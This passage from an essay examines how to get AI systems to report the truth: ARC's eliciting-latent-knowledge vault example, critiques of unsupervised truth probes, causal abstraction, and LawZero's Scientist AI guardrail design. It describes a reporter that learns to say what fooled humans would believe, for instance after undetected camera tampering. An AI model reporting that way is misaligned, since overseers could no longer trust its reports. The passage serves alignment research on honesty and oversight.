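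When Dawid and Skene published their method, nobody had shown under what conditions annotators' answers determine their error rates. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) lists later proofs, first for special cases such as yes-or-no questions that every annotator answers, and then for questions with more than two possible answers. It adds that the conditions are unclear for statistical models that include question difficulty. The proofs assume that annotators make mistakes independently, which may be a bad assumption for the language models that now do much annotation, since models trained on similar text may well share mistakes.

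### A reporter that predicts what people would say

The same problem arises when people train a network to answer questions truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A robber might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. To predict that image correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.

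Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms, for example by finding the diamond's position and checking whether it is inside the room. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would say.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
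| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes |

The training questions come from cases like the first two, so both reporters answer them correctly. The human simulator in effect treats "The diamond is in the room" as meaning "A person who saw this would say that the diamond is in the room". On that reading, a trainer fooled by the camera is not mistaken in labelling the answer "yes". Like the causal theorist's interpretation of "horse", this reading also covers cases nobody has labelled yet.

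Charity broke the tie correctly for Ann, Ben and Cal, but here it favours the wrong reading. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a trainer ever makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. The mistakes must be systematic, though, because neither reporter can predict a random slip, while a human simulator can learn to give the wrong answer wherever people reliably do.

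We can estimate this advantage by counting bits, as we did for the pupil's sums. Suppose trainers label a million cases, and one label in 1,000 is wrong in a way that the human simulator predicts perfectly. Recording which 1,000 labels differ from the direct translator's answers takes about 11,400 bits. The direct translator would have to be at least that much shorter than the human simulator for its total length, including this record, to be smaller.

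Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the advantage. Trainers could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, so that small human quirks don't count. A second AI system could point out how the trainers might be mistaken, and the trainers could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. They could also find and recheck the few labels that have unusual influence on the reporter. These measures help only if training favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect. Making training do so is the harder problem and the main subject of the 2021 report.

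### Why the wrong reading may be simple

Penalising complicated reporters is an obvious way to favour direct translators over human simulators, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it can fail. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, while a direct translator needs only to find where the predictor represents diamonds, rooms and so on, which seems shorter. However, the human model has a fixed length, and the length of the translation depends on the predictor. If the predictor describes the world in terms of rigid bodies, it may be easy to find the people in a room. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, the translation has to go through more and more layers. If the gap between human concepts and the predictor's is large enough, the human simulator is shorter.

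Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only totals for large squares of the grid, and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules that people use to predict how the objects behave grow more slowly. Once the objects are big enough, describing how people reason about them takes less space than describing the objects themselves.

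Williams's Pythagorean worlds, where each new layer of physics lengthened the definition of "cat", raised the same difficulty for Lewis. Lewis could answer that a human simulator's reading is less natural on his own measure, because defining "what a person would say" in terms of physics would presumably require describing a human brain, and defining a diamond wouldn't. That may be true, but a penalty on the reporter measures what the reporter has to add to the predictor, not how long a definition is in terms of physics. Christiano and colleagues note that a powerful predictor probably already contains a good model of people, which the reporter might reuse without adding much.

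Besides penalties on length, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers penalising a reporter for relying on results that come late in the predictor's calculation. This might favour a direct translator, which can look up where the diamond is as soon as the predictor has worked that out, over a human simulator, which has to wait for the predicted video. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell what people will believe therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, and the penalty would favour it.

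The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

Christiano and colleagues think the reporter should sometimes disagree with people. They imagine people who think that a vapour called miasma causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, since something real connects the cases and "miasma" is these people's word for it. But if someone poisoned the guests one by one, the reporter should say that miasma was not present, even though people who saw the results would say it was. The word refers to whatever normally explains such outbreaks, so people who apply it to the poisoning are wrong. Christiano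 and colleagues don't explicitly appeal to naturalness here, though someone still has to decide which causes count as normal. They treat that as a philosophical question and would not base a serious objection on it.

### Any feature can pass the consistency test

If human labels cause the trouble, we could try to find what is true without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a language model both versions of a question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations for each version into a probability that it is true. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, and Burns and colleagues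 expected few features other than truth to have this property. The probe's score, which training makes as low as possible, is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The squared difference penalises inconsistency, and the remaining term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for the other scores 0.01, while one that outputs 0.9 for both scores 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

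Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions passes this test perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its score would be zero, and a probe that answered every question correctly could do no better. There are over a million ways to divide 20 questions into two groups, and all of them pass. A second theorem shows that, with a symmetrical version of the score, we can turn any probe into one for any other division of the questions without changing the score.

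The test also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because a probe that gets every answer wrong is as consistent as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues therefore assumed that they could tell whether the answers were correct or reversed. Charity resolved the same ambiguity for the annotators.

The theorems show that such probes exist but not that training will find them. The probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the activations, so they may be unable to pick out an arbitrary set of questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on language models of the time, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of questions about whether a film review was positive. Accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. In runs that differed only in their random starting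 values, Burns's method produced a substantial number of probes that identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

In another experiment, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice about each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues then tried a subtler version, stating in the text that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies. Almost half of the probes from Burns's method gave Alice's answer to questions about companies but correct answers about other topics.

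These networks are old, and other methods might not be affected by a word like "Banana". The problem with Alice is more lasting, because a language model has to represent what different people believe in order to predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. More consistency tests wouldn't rule out "Alice would say so", since even Sider's madman never contradicted himself. However, Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the version where Alice states her opinion, the probes might have detected only whether two words in the text matched.

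*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) shared the aim of the 2021 report. It used probes meant to detect signs of the truth in a network's activations even when the network's output is false. Researchers can score such a probe only on questions whose answers they already know.

### Unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms

Looking at how a network computes its answers might help where testing the answers fails. Researchers who do this often use causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's internal states onto the algorithm's variables so that changes to one have the same effects as changes to the other. For example, they run the network on two inputs, copy the part that supposedly holds a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. If this test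 supported the algorithm "find out where the diamond is and report it", we would seem to have a direct translator.

This definition is far too easy to satisfy if the map can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task then maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that changing any one layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps. The theorem resembles Putnam's argument, with an algorithm in place of a theory and a network in place of the world.

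In the vault example, we therefore can't use causal abstraction with unrestricted maps to tell which reporter we have trained. The direct translator's algorithm and the human simulator's give the same answers on cases that people judge correctly. If the conditions hold, a reporter that gets those cases right maps perfectly onto both algorithms.

The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. In one task, a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the network has to supply "Juana". The algorithm under test has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, they got a perfect match on held-out test cases even from untrained models with random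 parameters. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

Restricting researchers to linear maps is much like restricting words to natural classes. It excludes maps devised to make the algorithm fit, so researchers can find that a network doesn't implement an algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction formally, and they cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The restriction also isn't enough to find the truth, since the probes that detected "Banana" were linear.

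Tests on new cases can also exclude contrived maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on different names, the match was poor, which suggests that the map had memorised the names. A human simulator would pass such a test, though, because it also predicts people's answers to new questions. To expose the simulator, trainers need cases where they know people are wrong, and undetectable tampering doesn't provide any.

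## Scientist AI: recorded claims and hidden truth variables

When people label false statements as true, training on those labels rewards a network for predicting what people say instead of what is true. The Scientist AI proposal is to record that someone made a claim without labeling the claim itself as true. If a website states that the earth is flat, the training data would record only that the website stated this, and the network would have to estimate separately whether the earth is flat.

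Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio created to develop it. The main component is a network called the Predictor. Given a statement y and some background x, it returns a number Q(y | x), which estimates how probable y is. Training should bring this number as close as possible to

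Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a dataset of n records, and P₀ is a prior, which gives the probabilities before accounting for the data. The prior favours short causal models, which are programs that compute whether each statement is true from the truth values of other statements. LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and separate code would block the action if that chance was too high.

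Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on things like the prior and the data, not on the effects the answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if the data are poor.

### Records of what people said

Every record in the dataset must be one of two kinds, and its syntax must show which. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. Most text is recorded as communication acts by default. This also works for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the record "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" does have a truth value.

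In one example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is accelerating upward, and it should give this a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Scientist AI* about the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. It is true that he wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't.

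Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting must achieve but give no finished algorithm. Their examples show that the sorting won't always be easy. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it isn't a measured value, the output of a program or a theorem. They also say that scientific theories count as communication acts when people communicate them, and a sentence like this one in an astronomy textbook seems to fit that category better.

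In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin suggested building a quick prototype by having existing language models label who said what and pick out the verified facts, starting with statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that a rough early version like this was the plan. Most of those statements would be true, but the list would also include any false statement that nearly everyone believes, so the problem the sorting is meant to solve would remain on a much smaller scale.

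### A truth variable for every claim

Even with the records sorted, a network could predict very well who says what without ever estimating whether any of it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include X among these statements. X is then a truth variable, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Training adjusts that probability according to how well X helps to explain the records. The Explainer can also add other hidden statements, such as that the speaker was joking or wanted to sell something.

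A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain bridge is closed today. The local newspaper would report a closure with probability 0.9 if the bridge was closed and 0.01 if it was open. If the newspaper reports that the bridge is closed, the probability that it really is closed becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91

Suppose the report comes instead from a prankster, who announces closures on 30% of days whether or not the bridge is closed. The probability stays at 0.1. Although the two sources used the same words, the Predictor can treat them differently because each record identifies the speaker.

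Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people can only ask an ordinary language model what a person would say. They could ask the Predictor that too, using the syntax for communication acts, but they could also ask whether X is true. These two questions correspond to the human-predicting reporter and the honest reporter in the vault example. Asking the second question helps only if the variable for X is actually about X, and people can't check this against the right answers because nobody has recorded them for most claims.

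### What ties the variable to its words

Bengio and colleagues rely on what they call semantic anchoring. They expect the Predictor to learn what a truth variable stands for from all the records that variable helps explain. These include paraphrases and translations of the claim, statements that follow from it or contradict it, measurements, and claims by different people at different times. The same string of words names both the truth variable and the content of the claim, so the shortest description of all this data should give both the same meaning. A hidden deviant meaning would make the description longer, so it would have to explain the records better to make up for the added length.

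The extra length would come largely from exceptions and added explanations. A single rule, that people tend to say things when they are true, helps to explain millions of records. If the variable "The bridge is closed" stood for the bridge being green, the model would need an exception to the rule for this sentence, another for "The bridge is shut" and another for the German translation. It would also need to explain why drivers who hear the sentence take a different route. The colour of the bridge doesn't help predict any of this, so the deviant meaning would not improve predictions enough to justify the extra length.

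A complete reversal, in which every truth variable has the opposite of its intended value, would be harder to exclude. The rule would then be that people tend to say things when they are false, which is just as short as the intended rule. The annotators' answers left the same ambiguity, and we had to assume that people are mostly right to resolve it. Here the factual observations can resolve it. They always enter the dataset as true, so if people also tend to report measurements correctly, the reversed rule fails for those reports.

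Two assumptions support the claim that the Predictor will be accurate. The first is that, given enough data, the causal models that explain the data best will usually give a central role to hidden facts about the world, and won't consist only of facts about who says what. Bengio and colleagues have several arguments for this:

- People's beliefs generally depend on how the world is, so a model that includes the world predicts their claims better.
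- One fact, such as that a compound has a certain property, can explain what people say in many contexts. A model without the fact has to account for each context separately.
- Facts constrain one another. Two people can contradict each other and both records will be true, but their claims can't both be.

The first of these arguments resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since it rests on the assumption that the facts usually cause people to say what they do. But this assumption is about causes, so it allows for claims that have some other cause.

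The second assumption is that a Predictor with enough data and computation will have semantic coverage, meaning that it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a question unless the data logically rule that reading out. If several readings remain possible, its answer should be correspondingly uncertain. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a statement about harm has several interpretations, the ambiguity should move the prediction away from 0 and 1, so the system will probably reject the request. In support of the assumption, Bengio and colleagues point to how well existing language models handle meaning, to anchoring, and to the way sentences get their meanings from their parts. They accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a truth variable stands for the intended thing.

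The conclusion that the Predictor is accurate assumes semantic coverage, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that the Predictor will read statements correctly. When asked after the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he had arguments that the meanings of hidden variables wouldn't drift, but couldn't completely rule it out.

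### Anchoring and eligibility

Anchoring and eligibility address much the same problem, though Bengio and colleagues don't compare them or cite Putnam, Davidson or Lewis. In their argument for semantic coverage, they say that a truth variable gets its meaning from its role in a network of constraints. If nothing else fixed its meaning, this would be a form of global descriptivism, and a contrived interpretation could satisfy every constraint. The penalty for length counts against such interpretations, as eligibility does on Lewis's account. Permuted interpretations might survive the penalty, but they don't change which statements are errors, so they make no difference to a system that only outputs the probabilities of statements.

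Lewis measures the length of a definition in terms of the fundamental properties of physics, while the causal models in this design use natural language, mathematics and computer code. "Horse" is short in that vocabulary because people already have a word for horses. This is closer to the parochial kind of eligibility that Williams considered, and it doesn't depend on how deep physics goes. The drawback is that the penalty follows human habits of classification, whether or not they match real similarities.

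Lewis also made naturalness part of what gives a word its meaning, but an engineer only needs a penalty that leads to the right answers. LawZero therefore doesn't need to answer Kripke's sceptic, as long as users agree about what they meant to ask.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest ways to test both assumptions in a finished system. To test the first, researchers could inspect what the Explainer proposes and check that the Predictor's answers about X fit its answers about who would assert X. To test the second, they could use pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as whether X is true and whether someone said X. Other tests check that paraphrases and translations get the same answer, that answers respect entailment and contradiction, and that the system can judge claims on topics where it has seen almost only communication acts. In the 2025 talk, Bengio proposed checking that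 the hidden variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean.

These tests would catch a variable that stood for the colour of a bridge, but would be less likely to catch one that stood for "Well-informed people would say X" rather than X, just as consistency tests couldn't rule out "Alice would say so". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to reveal everything it represents.

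### A figure in billions

Anchoring ties a truth variable to the usual meaning of the words that name it. The variable for a claim is named with the speaker's own words, so by default the claim is taken in the usual sense of those words. This causes trouble when the speaker used them in another sense.

British writers once commonly used "billion" for a million million, but now mostly follow American practice and use it for a thousand million. Suppose a writer says a country's debt was 5 billion, and we know from other records that it was 5 million million. In the modern sense, the figure is a thousand times too small. Either the writer made a mistake or used "billion" in the older sense.

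To compare the two explanations, we multiply the chance that the source used each meaning by the chance that it would then give this figure. All the inputs here are illustrative. We assume that a source makes a thousandfold error of this kind with probability 0.005 and otherwise almost always gives the right figure.

| Source and alternative meaning | Chance of the alternative meaning | Usual meaning plus an error | Better explanation |
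| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British, 1950: a million million | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002 | Different meaning, by about 300 to 1 |
| American, 2020: a million million | 0.0005 | 0.9995 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005 | Error, by about 10 to 1 |
| American, 2020: a meaning invented for this sentence alone | 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000001 | About 0.005 | Error, by about 5,000 to 1 |

The invented meaning might be "a million million in this sentence and a thousand million everywhere else". A length penalty of 20 bits makes it improbable. Without the penalty, we would treat it as no less likely than the usual meaning and favor it over an error by 200 to 1, much as we favored the bent rule over a slip in the pupil's sum.

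The verdict differs between the British source and the American one because of when and where each was writing, and a communication act records both. The penalty contributes little to the difference, since the candidate meanings are the same in both cases and a million million is about as simple as a thousand million.

The example also shows when the savings from a deviant meaning would exceed its penalty. An error with a probability of 0.005 carries a penalty of 7.6 bits. If a new meaning carries a one-time penalty of 20 bits and makes three such figures correct, it saves 22.9 bits and becomes the better explanation.

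As with the pupil who gave the same wrong answer twice, the better explanation for the 2020 American source can depend on whether its errors are independent. If it gives two figures that are each a thousand times too small, and the errors are independent, the older meaning of "billion" becomes the better explanation by about 20 to 1. But if it copied both figures from a table with the wrong heading, it made only one error, and error is still the better explanation by about 10 to 1.

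The design could carry out this reasoning, but the rule about truth variables doesn't guarantee that it will. The rule requires a variable for "The debt was 5 billion", but not one for what the source meant by "billion". If the Explainer never proposes one for the meaning, the Predictor has to treat the British newspaper as mistaken when it was right. Training should encourage the Explainer to propose one, because the older meaning would account for many British figures at once. But the hypothesis that British writers in 1950 regularly understated large sums by a factor of a thousand would account for them too. Other records can distinguish the two hypotheses. A British dictionary of the time might define a billion as a million million, or an article might give the same sum as "5 billion" and as "5,000,000 million".

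Taking the newspaper at face value does the most harm when we have no other evidence about the debt. In that case, on the assumptions above and with no prior opinion about the debt's size, we should give only about a 40% probability to its having been 5 thousand million. A Predictor that assumed the modern meaning would give 99.5%.

Semantic coverage doesn't obviously prevent such a mistake, since its definition concerns the intended reading of a question put to the Predictor. Someone who asks today whether the debt was 5 billion means 5 thousand million, and the Predictor may interpret the question correctly but misinterpret the newspaper. The paraphrase test might even encourage this, because "5 billion" and "5,000 million" are paraphrases today but weren't for many British writers in 1950. A better test would use pairs of records that differ only in the date or country of the source.

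Another solution would be to add the missing context when sorting the data. Bengio and colleagues already do this with "Red is the best color", which they turn into a statement about what someone prefers. Similarly, the record could note that the newspaper was using "billion" in the older British sense. But then whoever sorts the data has to decide, for each doubtful claim, whether the speaker made an error or meant something different, and there is no algorithm for this yet.

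Bengio and colleagues could reply that a few misreadings wouldn't make the system dangerous in the sense that concerns them. Their safety argument addresses harms that would require many wrong predictions all favouring the same outcome, and it excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. That reply is fair as far as safety goes, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how large the debt was.

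### When every source makes the same mistake

Fornasiere and colleagues consider a case in which someone floods the Internet with text saying that the earth is flat. A language model trained on that text in the usual way would say so too, and every extra copy would make the problem worse. In the Scientist AI design, the extra copies would mainly be evidence about the people who posted them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a group with false beliefs explains such posts better than a flat earth does, because that explanation is consistent with everything else we know about the planet.

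Repetition is weaker evidence for a claim when the sources could share a mistake. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, every source asserts it, and if it is false, each source has a 20% chance of asserting it by mistake. When ten sources all assert it and their mistakes are independent, the odds that it is true are about 10 million to 1. But if there is a 1% chance that, when the claim is false, a single mistake has spread to every source, the odds are only about 100 to 1, and they stay there even if a thousand more sources assert it. The Explainer can propose such a shared cause, which Dawid and Skene's model couldn't represent.

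But odds of 100 to 1 still mean confidence in a claim that may be false. The best remedy is a factual observation. Suppose a measurement gives a result that had a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is false and only a 1 in 100,000 chance if it is true. The odds are then about 900 to 1 against the claim, however many people repeat it. We have many measurements like this for the shape of the earth. Bengio said in the interview that there are usually only communication acts for most of the topics people want to ask about, such as psychology, history and what people want.

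If every source shares an error and no observation contradicts it, the Predictor will probably repeat it. In a dataset that ends in Ptolemy's time, most astronomers agree that the Sun goes round the Earth, and their measurements of the planets fit his model quite well. A Predictor trained on these records should assign a fairly high probability to his model. It would be honest in Bengio's sense, because its answer would match what the prior and the data support.

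The design at least allows that everyone might be wrong. "The Sun goes round the Earth" has a truth variable separate from the records of who asserts it, so the Predictor's answer could change when new measurements arrived. If the sentence just meant whatever astronomers agreed on, no measurement could have shown that they were mistaken. The design gives less support to the suggestion that a whole community misapplies "knows" in Gettier cases, because no measurement would bear on it. Only the length penalty could count against the community's verdict, and semantic coverage would require the Predictor to remain uncertain if the verdict might reflect what people mean by the word.

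### Language models and speakers' false beliefs

LawZero is still developing the system, so nobody can yet say how well a full version would separate claims from facts. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary language models can keep a person's belief apart from the truth. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, they gave 24 models KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions covering 13 kinds of task. In some tasks, the model must confirm that a person holds the belief they say they hold. If a user says that she believes the earth is flat and asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes.

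All the models had trouble when the user's belief was false. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2% accuracy to 64.4%, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* reports that the most recent models in the study were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, so the difficulty wasn't mainly a lack of factual knowledge.

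In an earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the models scored 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own. So they could often attribute a belief to someone else even when they failed to attribute one to the user. One possible explanation is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and the models were responding to the false claim instead of the question. Their answers resemble those of an interpreter too charitable to admit that the speaker has made a mistake, but they may have a different cause. *Belief in the Machine* also found that the models did not robustly grasp that people can only know what is true.

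GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and these figures may not apply to the models that have replaced them. Work from 2026 mostly uses a different test, which psychologists devised for children. In it, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, a child or a model has to use Sally's false belief and ignore where the marble actually is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies usually found that language models were somewhat sensitive to such beliefs, but less so than people, and that small changes to the story easily disrupted their answers.

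One study covers 41 models whose parameters are public. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that this study found larger models more sensitive to what a character knows, and the paper's own experiments point the same way. This is encouraging, but a model that can predict where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne test may still fail to acknowledge a user's false belief, since the two tasks differ in what they require.

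These weaknesses could affect Scientist AI if LawZero uses language models to sort its data or retrains one to build early versions. Sorting is less demanding than KaBLE, because a communication act records only that someone said something. The Explainer's task is harder, because a woman who says that the earth is flat may believe it, be joking, or be repeating what a friend told her. The design always includes a variable for whether the earth is flat, but it leaves the Explainer to propose one for whether she believes it.
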